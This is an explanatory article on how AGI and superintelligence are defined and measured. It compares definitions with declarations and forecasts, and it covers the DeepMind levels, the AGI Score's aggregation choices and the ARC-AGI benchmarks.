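# Defining AGI and Superintelligence by Capability or Declaring Their Arrival by Date

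## What a definition, a declaration and a forecast of AGI each claim

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Most people who use the term would accept that definition, but they disagree about which tasks the range includes, which people the AI has to match, and how closely. The disagreement matters in practice because several of the largest AI companies name AGI as their goal, and some of their leaders have begun to announce that it has arrived or to name the year when it will. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people, or whole organisations of people, at nearly all cognitive tasks.

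### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about arms races. Gubrud feared that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would push rival powers towards war. He used the phrase for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that could serve in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could replace people in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle.

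Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's phrase, and a few years later other people came up with it again. Two AI researchers, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, were editing a book on attempts to build AI with broad abilities. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that the working title was "Real AI", which he knew would annoy people, so in about 2002 he emailed friends for something better. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it but preferred it to the alternatives. The book, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007), came out at the end of 2006. In the meantime, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), Gubrud, whom the group didn't know, had claimed the term as his own in an online discussion. Legg recalls that the group's response was roughly "who are you?" The group looked it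 up and found that Gubrud was right.

The word "general" marked a contrast with "narrow". In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel complained that nearly the whole field was building programs that each did one specialised job, such as playing chess, diagnosing illness or proving theorems. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, was the obvious example. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the new name as an attempt to return to the field's original goal. But Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, heard it as a pejorative that divided her colleagues into those doing serious work and those wasting their time. She points out that some of the supposedly frivolous work on games later helped to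 advance machine intelligence.

Goertzel and Pennachin's book loosely described AGI as systems with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied complex problems and learn to solve problems their builders didn't anticipate. This description requires learning but omits any comparison with people, and the omission was deliberate. In the opening chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel call human intelligence "not all that general" because so much of it serves vision, movement and social life. Goertzel still regards the human level as an arbitrary point on the scale.

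The companies went back to defining AGI by comparison with people. Legg went on to found DeepMind with Demis Hassabis, who made building general intelligence the laboratory's mission. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *AGI*, a short guide from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, cites statements of the same ambition from xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

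Definitions of AGI also dropped physical work over the same years. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine that could read Shakespeare and grease a car. Once it was clear that robots would keep having trouble with doorknobs and laundry, Mitchell says, the usual definitions narrowed to cognitive tasks, and then to whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, even leaves out the words "industrial or military" when it quotes Gubrud's definition.

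### Three statements that share a word

A definition of AGI is a standard for what would count as AGI, a declaration is a claim that AGI has arrived, and a forecast is a claim about when it will arrive. People often confuse the three, partly because one sentence, such as "we are two years from AGI", can sound like all of them.

A definition can be more or less clear and useful, but no experiment can show it to be false. The definition in OpenAI's charter describes what would count as AGI and makes no prediction.

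A declaration that AGI has arrived is a claim about the world, but it can be false only if the person making it has committed to a definition. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has made such declarations both with and without a definition. In an interview described in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he said that AGI had already arrived. His test was whether an AI agent could create an app worth a billion dollars, even if the app soon faded. He added that the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia was zero. His test sets a very low bar, but anyone can check whether such an app exists. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Huang said again that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman spoke of "the AGI era". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition, a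 test or a level of evidence for these statements. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads Brockman's phrase as a claim about history, like a claim about when the smartphone era started. That reading seems fair, and it means that no measurement of Astra could refute Brockman's claim.

Forecasts add a date, which makes them feel precise. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* recounts that Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away in December 2025 and by May 2026 was suggesting about 2030 or a little sooner. By October he expected it within two to three years. Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* gives his definition of AGI as a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain. If he meant the same thing each time, the shrinking interval is evidence of how fast he thinks the technology is moving.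 But he could have given the same dates without learning anything new about AI if he had loosened the definition along the way.

The forecast "AGI will arrive by 2028" can't be checked without a definition of AGI. At the end of 2028, someone using OpenAI's charter would survey paid work, while someone using Hassabis's definition would examine memory, learning, reasoning and the brain's other abilities. Some people would say AGI had arrived years earlier. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that it was already here, because large language models, which learn by predicting the next word of a text, could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that they treat how general a system is and how good it is as separate dimensions. For example, the early language models were general but barely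 articulate, while a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. On that view, AGI requires only generality, and people still waiting for it are waiting for something closer to superintelligence.

Two people can agree about every system built so far and still predict that AGI will arrive in years a decade apart. Even if they name the same year, they may expect quite different machines. Readers can check a predicted date only if it comes with a definition specific enough to test.

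### The parts of a capability claim

A capability-based definition states what a system must be able to do, regardless of when it does it. It can be checked only if it specifies the tasks, the people the system is compared with (the comparison group), the score at which the label applies (the threshold), the test conditions, and who judges the result. Researchers call turning a general definition into tasks and scores operationalization. Most published definitions are far from fully operationalized. The table shows how much five of them specify. The last comes from One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a newsletter piece about a recent Anthropic model.

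| Definition | Tasks | Comparison group | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | Industrial and military operations that need intelligence | The human brain | Rivals or surpasses it; usable in essentially any phase |
| Goertzel and Pennachin's book, 2007 | Varied complex problems, including unforeseen ones | None | None stated |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Economically valuable work | "Humans" | Better at most of it |
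| METR | Non-physical work, including projects that last months | Experts | Automates the vast majority |
| One Useful Thing | Intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer | Most human experts | As good at most of them |

Changing the comparison group alone can change whether a system counts as AGI. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system could beat the median member of that sample at drafting contracts and still lose to every practising lawyer. The charter's word, "humans", could refer to either group.

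A capability threshold also depends on how often the system has to succeed. According to Huxiu, raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% cuts the length of task that a leading model can finish on its own from 12 hours to 70 minutes. A definition that only requires a system to be "able to" do the work doesn't specify which success rate applies.

Test conditions cover everything around the model during the test. The largest item is usually the harness, the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including the harness, because that is what people will use. They concede that this is awkward, like concluding that a person becomes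 more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They also want private test questions, because a system's score is weak evidence of its ability if it has already seen the answers.

A definition should also cover the time and resources a system uses. A program that fixes a bug in one minute is not equivalent to one that takes six hours, even if both fixes work. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, would not call today's models AGI, partly because they use so much text and computing power to do what they do. The amount of human help matters as well. The charter's phrase "highly autonomous" rules out a system that needs a person to step in every half hour, but it doesn't specify how much help is too much.

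None of the five definitions in the table specifies who should judge whether a system meets it. Burnell and colleagues ask for an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results. At present, the people who announce AGI tend to run companies that sell it or the chips it runs on. jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)* predicts that some company will declare AGI, everyone will argue online about whether it counts, and the world will look much the same the next morning. The immediate effect may be that small, but governments have started to put the term into strategies and policies, where the choice of definition could determine which systems a rule covers. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, thinks a regulation that fits all the definitions is "simply impossible".

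### Jaggedness

For a long time, the differences between definitions of AGI did not seem urgent because the definitions seemed to describe the same machine. People assumed, based on human abilities, that a computer that could do most jobs would also learn new skills, remember its colleagues and hold a conversation. Psychologists have long observed that a person who does well on one set of cognitive questions tends to do well on others, a pattern they call the g factor. Goertzel saw the link between the g factor and the phrase "general intelligence" as one of the new term's strengths. When abilities are correlated in this way, a test of one is a reasonable test of the others.

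Abilities that usually occur together in people do so much less in AI systems. This unevenness is called jaggedness. A system can be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, including tasks that people find trivial. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, has said that leading models solve complex mathematical problems and then struggle with "some very dumb problems". This is also why human exams are misleading when used to test AI. Mitchell points out that a person who passes the bar exam can probably do much of a lawyer's other work, but a machine with the same mark may not be able to.

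One Useful Thing calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI under the definition in the table, and finds that its remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts. Brockman expects AGI itself to be jagged, with a floor high enough to cover almost any intellectual task on a computer. Whether a system with such gaps counts as AGI depends on the threshold. Each ability that matters has its own date on which AI overtakes the comparison group. A definition that requires every ability is met at the latest of those dates, one that requires most of them, counted equally, is met at about the median date, and one that rests on a single ability is met when AI reaches that ability. If AI improved evenly, the dates would be close together and the choice of definition would hardly matter, but jaggedness spreads them out. This is how Agüera y Arcas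 and Norvig can place AGI in 2023 or before and Hassabis in 2028 or 2029 without either side being wrong about what the machines can do.

Suppose a company builds a system that writes software better than most professionals but cannot retain what it learned yesterday. (The weakness is not far-fetched: Hassabis lists continual learning and memory among the problems that researchers still have to solve.) Three one-line definitions are in circulation:

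- The coding definition: AI that writes software better than most professionals.
- The office definition: AI that does most computer-based jobs as well as the people who hold them.
- The full-range definition: AI that matches a typical adult at every major cognitive ability, learning and memory included.

The system is AGI under the coding definition but not under the full-range definition, and getting better at programming will not bring it any closer to meeting that one. It is not yet clear whether the system meets the office definition. That depends on how many jobs require carrying lessons from one day to the next, and on the test conditions. The system may get through a month of accounts without trouble if the harness lets it keep a file of notes and reread it each morning, but it will repeat its mistakes if each day starts blank.

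The company's chief executive, who uses the coding definition, declares that AGI has arrived. A rival who uses the full-range definition forecasts that it will arrive in 2031. If memory is the only gap and engineers close it in 2031, both will have been right by their own definitions.

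## Comparing AI with people: Google DeepMind's levels and the AGI Score

The chief executive and the rival in that example could compare their claims if they had a common scale. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, proposed one that replaces the single line between AGI and everything else with a series of levels. Two more frameworks have followed, one that scores a system out of 100 and one that profiles its strengths and weaknesses. All three compare AI with people, but they choose different people and combine the results differently, which greatly affects how close to AGI a system appears to be.

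### Levels of performance and breadth

Morris and colleagues drew their criteria for a good definition from nine existing ones, including Gubrud's, the Turing test and OpenAI's charter. In their view, a definition should be based on what a system can do, not how it does it, so consciousness and humanlike thinking are irrelevant. Physical tasks should be optional, but metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, are essential. The system should only have to be capable of the tasks, because if deployment were required, legal or safety barriers could keep a capable system from counting as AGI. The tasks should also be ones that people value, even if they are harder to score than the usual tests.

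The scale has two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. The examples in the table are from Morris and colleagues (2023).

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
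| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
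| 5: Superhuman | Better than all people | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | None yet; this cell is their definition of superintelligence |

The percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. For example, a system at the 90th percentile in English writing does better than 90% of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models were Competent at a few tasks, such as writing short essays and simple programs, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics and anything that depended on getting facts right. They therefore classed ChatGPT and its competitors as "Emerging AGI". *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a paper that compares AI testing with human intelligence testing, mistakenly says they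 were rated as Competent narrow AI and not as genuine AGI at any level. The mistake is understandable because the 2023 table also lists language models as Competent narrow systems for the few tasks they did well.

The group has since revised the paper and retitled it *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. The September 2025 version renames level 4, originally "Virtuoso", but keeps the 2023 placements and their date, so it is not evidence about where models from 2025 or 2026 belong.

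The levels help explain the disagreement over whether AGI is already here, because the two sides may only be thinking of different levels. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at Emerging AGI, which is why those two could declare AGI in 2023. Legg's own definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, fits Competent AGI. So does a test from the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman, in which an AI has several months to turn $100,000 into $1 million. The definition in OpenAI's charter fits Exceptional AGI.

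The framework is much less specific about breadth. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks, and a system is Expert at six of them and Emerging at the other four. The system is an Expert AGI if "most" means more than half, but an Emerging AGI if it means nine in ten. Morris and colleagues expect the required share to be very high but below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too. They leave the exact number as an open research question, along with which tasks belong in the benchmark and whether any of them, such as learning, should be compulsory.

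It is easier to show that a system has not reached a level than that it has, because testers only have to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Morris and colleagues therefore want testers to keep adding new tasks, and to grant the level once the remaining failures are too specialised or odd to matter in practice.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the scale has five grades of performance but only two of breadth, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks. A system that handles half of all office work is neither narrow nor general in any ordinary sense. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they instead propose five levels of generality, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied those tasks are. This seems like an improvement, because most definitions of AGI differ on the range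 of tasks.

In the 2023 paper, Morris and colleagues also draw two distinctions that are useful for judging announcements. First, a system can be capable of one level but perform at a lower one in practice. They estimated that DALL-E 2 could draw at Expert level but often delivered only Competent results, because most users couldn't write the prompts that produced its best work. Second, they put autonomy on a separate scale, which runs from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that acts alone. A developer could build an Exceptional AGI that waits for instructions. That system would not obviously meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires high autonomy.

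### Ten faculties and a sample of people

*Levels of AGI* had no benchmark, and DeepMind returned to the problem in March 2026. Burnell and colleagues, who include Morris and Legg, divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and resisting habitual responses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of the basic faculties.

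In their procedure, testers first give the AI system many tasks for each faculty, all with private questions. The tasks vary in format and difficulty, since a quirk of one format can raise or lower a score for reasons unrelated to ability. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the testers calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentiles, with no combined score.

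According to Burnell and colleagues, a system below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle in some real situations. A system above the median on all ten faculties should do well in many such situations. One at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, but the researchers would want more scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because no sample contains the full range of human ability.

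Being above the median on all ten faculties is harder than it sounds. Burnell and colleagues describe such a system as able to match at least half of the sample. It beats half of the people on each faculty, but a different half each time. If the ten faculties were unrelated, a person would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of being below the median on every one, so a system exactly at the median throughout would beat about 0.1% of people at everything. Abilities are correlated in people, which raises the figure. It would be 1 in 11, or about 9%, if scores followed a normal distribution and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5. The same share of people would be above the median on all ten.

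The paper's three profiles describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues did not run the procedure on a real model, and they don't think existing benchmarks are good enough to do it reliably. Useful tests exist for problem solving, perception and knowledge of the world, but there are large gaps for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good tests are public, so the team was working with academics on private replacements. A real profile would also need error bars, since a model can give very different results when it repeats the same task.

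Researchers don't yet know how well a profile would predict performance at work. A system that plans badly will plausibly fail at long projects, but Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still have to demonstrate such links. They recommend that anyone who wants to use a system for a particular job also test it on that job.

### The AGI Score

Five months before DeepMind published its procedure, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported scores for real models. It defines AGI as AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Dan Hendrycks works at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and his many co-authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about language models.

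Hendrycks and colleagues take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a leading account of human intelligence. Psychologists built the theory over more than a century using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. It arranges abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and narrow ones such as mentally rotating a shape at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and made each worth 10% of the total score. A score of 100% signifies AGI.

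| Ability | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reordering a list held in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
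| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Solving a maze, generating a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reacting to a signal, reading quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the AGI Score gives figures only for GPT-4, released in 2023, and GPT-5, released in 2025. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so the 57% score reflects GPT-5's performance in 2025 rather than the current state of AI. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% within the next year was unlikely.

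Of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4, 17 came from reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning. Another 10 came from vision and hearing, which the tested version of GPT-4 did not have at all, and the remaining 3 came from knowledge and working memory. GPT-5 made no progress in storage, retrieval or speed. Those three areas account for 23 of the 43 points it still lacked, which is a reason to doubt a forecast based on a straight line through the two totals, which would reach 100% in early 2029.

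The detailed weights are also somewhat arbitrary. Planning a sequence of actions is worth one point out of 100, as is moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately. Avoiding invented facts is worth four. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that other weights would be reasonable and say they chose equal ones to reward breadth.

Graders also have some freedom to choose questions, because the definition specifies tasks and gives examples but doesn't include a fixed set of questions. Anyone can test a model and publish an estimate. Hendrycks and colleagues see this as a strength because developers can train a model to do well on a fixed dataset without giving it the ability the dataset was meant to test. Graders can also switch to better questions as they appear. But two graders could give the same model different scores, and readers would have to decide which to believe.

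### How the averaging changes the answer

In the total, the ten abilities are interchangeable. GPT-5's scores of 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3 add up to 57, and an extra point in mathematics would raise the total as much as an extra point in memory. This is a sensible assumption if strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, as when a forgetful employee works quickly enough to compensate.

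A geometric mean instead multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. GPT-5's geometric mean is therefore 0%. This is appropriate if a system that lacks any one of the abilities is not generally intelligent at all. A geometric mean also rewards proportional improvement, so raising one score from 1 to 2 helps as much as raising another from 5 to 10.

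Hendrycks and colleagues chose the sum, but some of what they write fits the geometric mean better. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, and they warn that a system could score 90% in total but have no long-term storage, a form of amnesia that would severely limit what it could do. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

However, the geometric mean has its own serious flaw, which shows up if we change only GPT-5's storage score.

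| Storage score (out of 10) | Equal-weight total | Geometric mean | Lowest single ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 57.1% | 39% | 1% |
| 1 | 58% | 49% | 10% |
| 10 | 67% | 61% | 30% |

Scoring a tenth of a point for memory storage instead of zero raises the geometric mean from 0% to 39%, while a perfect storage score would add only another 22 percentage points. The geometric mean is too sensitive to the difference between no ability and a trace of it to be reliable, particularly when graders score the tests in whole points. The sum has the opposite problem, since whether the system can remember anything hardly affects it.

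Changing the weights makes less difference than changing the formula. GPT-5 would score 51% if storage counted for 20% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, and 60% if speed and hearing didn't count.

*Levels of AGI* in effect combines scores in another way, by rating a system on the performance it reaches on at least a required share of tasks. Under this rule, GPT-5 would get 4 out of 10 if six of the ten abilities had to reach that score, 3 if nine did, and 0 if all ten did. Being brilliant at mathematics wouldn't raise the result, because the rule ignores how far a system's best abilities exceed the required score.

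*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a stricter alternative. It groups tests into families such as reasoning, memory and social interaction, and a system's score for a family is its worst result on any set of tests in it. A system reaches a given level only if it passes a threshold in every family. If we apply this scoring rule to the AGI Score, treating the parts of each ability as the sets of tests, GPT-5 keeps full marks for reading and writing and for mathematics, and gets half marks for general knowledge because of a weak result on culture. Its other seven scores are zero. In reasoning, for example, it got full marks for deduction but nothing for adapting to a rule it had to infer from feedback.

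A worst-case score is hard to inflate, because a developer can't offset a weakness with a strength. But each new set of tests can only lower the score or leave it unchanged, and one badly designed test could give a good system a low score. The paper's own "AGI" level requires sustained, autonomous self-improvement across varied tests, which is very different from matching an educated adult.

The zero for storage also depends on what counts as memory. Developers often work around the problem by including past material in a model's input or letting it search a database, so that it can consult information it hasn't learned. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create an illusion of generality. They expect long inputs to become too expensive and unwieldy for work that builds on weeks of experience. Burnell and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately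 ignore how a system remembers and measure how well it keeps track of information over time, testing the whole system with its built-in tools. But they note that a test of historical knowledge would measure search ability instead if the system could search the internet. A model that keeps good notes might therefore pass DeepMind's memory tests while Hendrycks and colleagues still regard it as lacking long-term memory.

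### Skilled, representative or well-educated people

*Levels of AGI* compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill. Burnell and colleagues compare it with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The AGI Score uses a well-educated adult as its standard.

The same performance can rank very differently in the first two groups. Suppose that 2% of the representative sample can read Korean, and that an AI system reads it better than 30% of those people. It is below the 50th percentile of skilled adults, so it isn't Competent on DeepMind's 2023 scale. But it outperforms everyone in the representative sample who can't read Korean (98%) and 30% of those who can (another 0.6%), which puts it at the 98.6th percentile. In general, if a share *s* of people have a skill, and a system outperforms a share *p* of them and everyone without it, then it outperforms (1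 − *s*) + *s* × *p* of the whole sample. The two percentiles are almost the same when nearly everyone has the skill, as with following a conversation, but a system with a rare skill ranks near the top of the whole sample even if most people with that skill outperform it.

Language models have read far more widely than any person, so they tend to do especially well on rare knowledge. A comparison with ordinary adults will therefore favor them on specialist questions. The effect on a DeepMind profile should be smaller than in the Korean example, because each of the ten faculties combines many tasks and most don't depend on specialist knowledge. It would be largest for memory, which in DeepMind's list includes legal, medical and financial knowledge.

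The well-educated adult is harder to define. Hendrycks and colleagues say they do not mean a superhuman combination of everything educated people know, and they leave out specialised professional know-how. But their sample questions include calculus, the shape of the sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council. They acknowledge that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every area tested, which is more than having a college degree. Many graduates would presumably lose points. Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier efforts, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. The criticism seems right, since a score of 57% would be much easier to interpret if readers knew what a sample of graduates scored.

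The best comparison group depends on the purpose. An employer who wants to know whether an AI can do accounting should compare it with accountants, because those are the people employers hire for that work. A representative sample of adults is better for finding out whether a system lacks an ability that almost everyone has, such as remembering events from last week.

### Whether "human-level" has a fixed meaning

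*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that the idea of human-level intelligence fails whichever group of people is chosen as the standard. People differ in ability, culture, education and access to tools, and there is no agreed set of tasks on which to compare them. Even within a fixed group, Majumdar says, people aren't general in any formal sense. They are good at what their surroundings have prepared them for, and they fail at large sums that a cheap calculator can do.

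He proposes instead that anyone claiming AGI specify four things: a family of tasks, the frequency of each task, a measure of performance, and a budget of time, computing power, memory and tools. He argues that without them, "this system is AGI" is undefined, and so neither true nor false.

The objection about the comparison group is convincing against the slogan "human-level AI" but weaker against the frameworks. Morris and colleagues had made a similar complaint in 2023, that Legg's definition does not specify which tasks or which people it means. Burnell and colleagues specify a sample of people and require them to work under the same conditions as the AI. Their choice of sample is somewhat arbitrary, and samples from different countries would give different percentiles, but an arbitrary standard can still be usable if everyone knows what it is.

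Tools are a harder problem because they can change the human baseline over time. Morris and colleagues discuss whether the comparison group should be allowed to use AI. They suggest that the answer may depend on the task, and that it would make little sense to compare a self-driving car with a driver without modern safety aids. If people take the tests with AI assistants, each new model may also raise human scores, so a system could improve without rising in percentile.

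Majumdar's point about tasks is also more damaging. *Levels of AGI* has neither the explicit task weights of the AGI Score nor the list of abilities to cover in DeepMind's later framework, so two people could apply it honestly and put the same system at different levels.

He also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can cost a system its AGI status, because it may fail badly on a cluster of tasks that the original mix barely included. How much this matters depends on what counts as small. Replacing 1% of the tasks can lower an average score by at most one percentage point, so only a system that had barely qualified would lose the label. But if a small change means rewording every task slightly, the system might fail all of the new versions. Testers can check for this by rephrasing questions, which Hendrycks and colleagues recommend mainly to catch models trained on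 the test.

Majumdar also shows that no computer program can certify AGI correctly and completely. He relies on work in the tradition of Rice's theorem, which rules out any program that could determine, for every other program, whether it has a given property of behaviour. This limit applies equally to ordinary software. No program can always determine whether another will ever print a particular word, but engineers still learn a great deal by testing. The 2023 paper requires only enough testing to assume generality "for practical purposes", which Majumdar's result doesn't rule out.

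### Whether one score can describe an AI system

The other objection is that general intelligence may be a useful idea for people but a poor one for AI. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* calls it surprising that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without using research on human testing, which already has a definition based on the g factor, the correlation among people's cognitive abilities.

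There could be a g factor for AI systems too. Hendrycks and colleagues cite studies in which the capabilities of various systems correlated strongly with the computing power used in their initial training. The two models they scored are consistent with this, since GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 on all ten abilities, but two models are too few to establish a pattern. A single number could be a fair way to rank such systems.

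But a g factor describes how systems differ from one another, and it doesn't imply that any one system is equally good at everything. GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 on every ability, yet its own scores range from 0 to 10. Most people with a total of 57% would have roughly similar abilities, because nobody with a healthy brain gets full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new memories, but AIs with that total could differ widely. The total is therefore more useful for comparing one model with the next than for estimating how far either is from a person.

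The people who built these frameworks mostly accept this. Burnell and colleagues publish no total, and Morris and colleagues want each model's documentation to show its mix of levels. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total could mislead, although their abstract gives the two totals without the component scores. They also resist the conclusion that AI is too jagged to understand systematically, and their table supports them by showing quite clearly where the gaps were in 2025.

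Human categories may not be the right ones for the profile. Factor analysis groups abilities that rise and fall together across people, but those abilities may not do so across machines. Morris and colleagues cautioned in 2023 that tests designed for people may not measure the same thing in a computer. Burnell and colleagues expect AI to develop abilities that their list doesn't cover, and note that some systems already perceive the world with lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

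A good score might also reflect the training data more than the system's ability to handle new tasks. The AI researcher François Chollet has argued since 2019 that benchmarks measure skill, which a developer can increase with enough training data, while intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills.

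## ARC-AGI-3: how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar tasks

Chollet's objection applies to most tests of AI. Beating everyone at Go shows how much a program has practised Go, but not how it would cope with a game nobody had prepared it for. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) quotes Chollet's full definition of intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" relative to what the system already knew, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from that experience. By this definition, if two systems become equally good at something, the one that started with less knowledge and practised less is more intelligent.

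Chollet and his colleagues therefore define AGI in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Nobody can test every skill, so the foundation, which Chollet started with Mike Knoop, tests systems on small samples of tasks meant to be new to everyone.

### The grid puzzles

The first version, ARC-AGI-1, dates from 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules require only basic ideas about objects and geometry. Every puzzle is different, so memorising old ones shouldn't help, and each has too few examples for ordinary statistical learning. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle.

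AI systems scored below 20% on the first version of ARC-AGI until 2024, according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). The breakthrough came with OpenAI's o1 and o3, models that reason at length before they answer. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that combine several rules and take people about five minutes. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24%. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The first version had remained difficult for AI systems for about five years, and the second for less than a year and a half.

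Some of that progress may have been what Chollet was trying to rule out. A developer can have a model invent ARC-style puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. The private test puzzles then resemble puzzles the model has already seen. ARC Prize believes this happened, deliberately or not. Its best evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received puzzles as plain grids of numbers. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

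### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small, original video games. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so reflexes don't matter. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols.

A model receives each screen as text, with a prompt that says only that it is playing a game and should try to win. It has to discover what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to achieve it. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. ARC Prize published 25 games as a demonstration. It keeps 55 private for testing commercial models and another 55 for its competition. The private games are harder and mostly use different mechanics, so practice on the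 public ones helps less.

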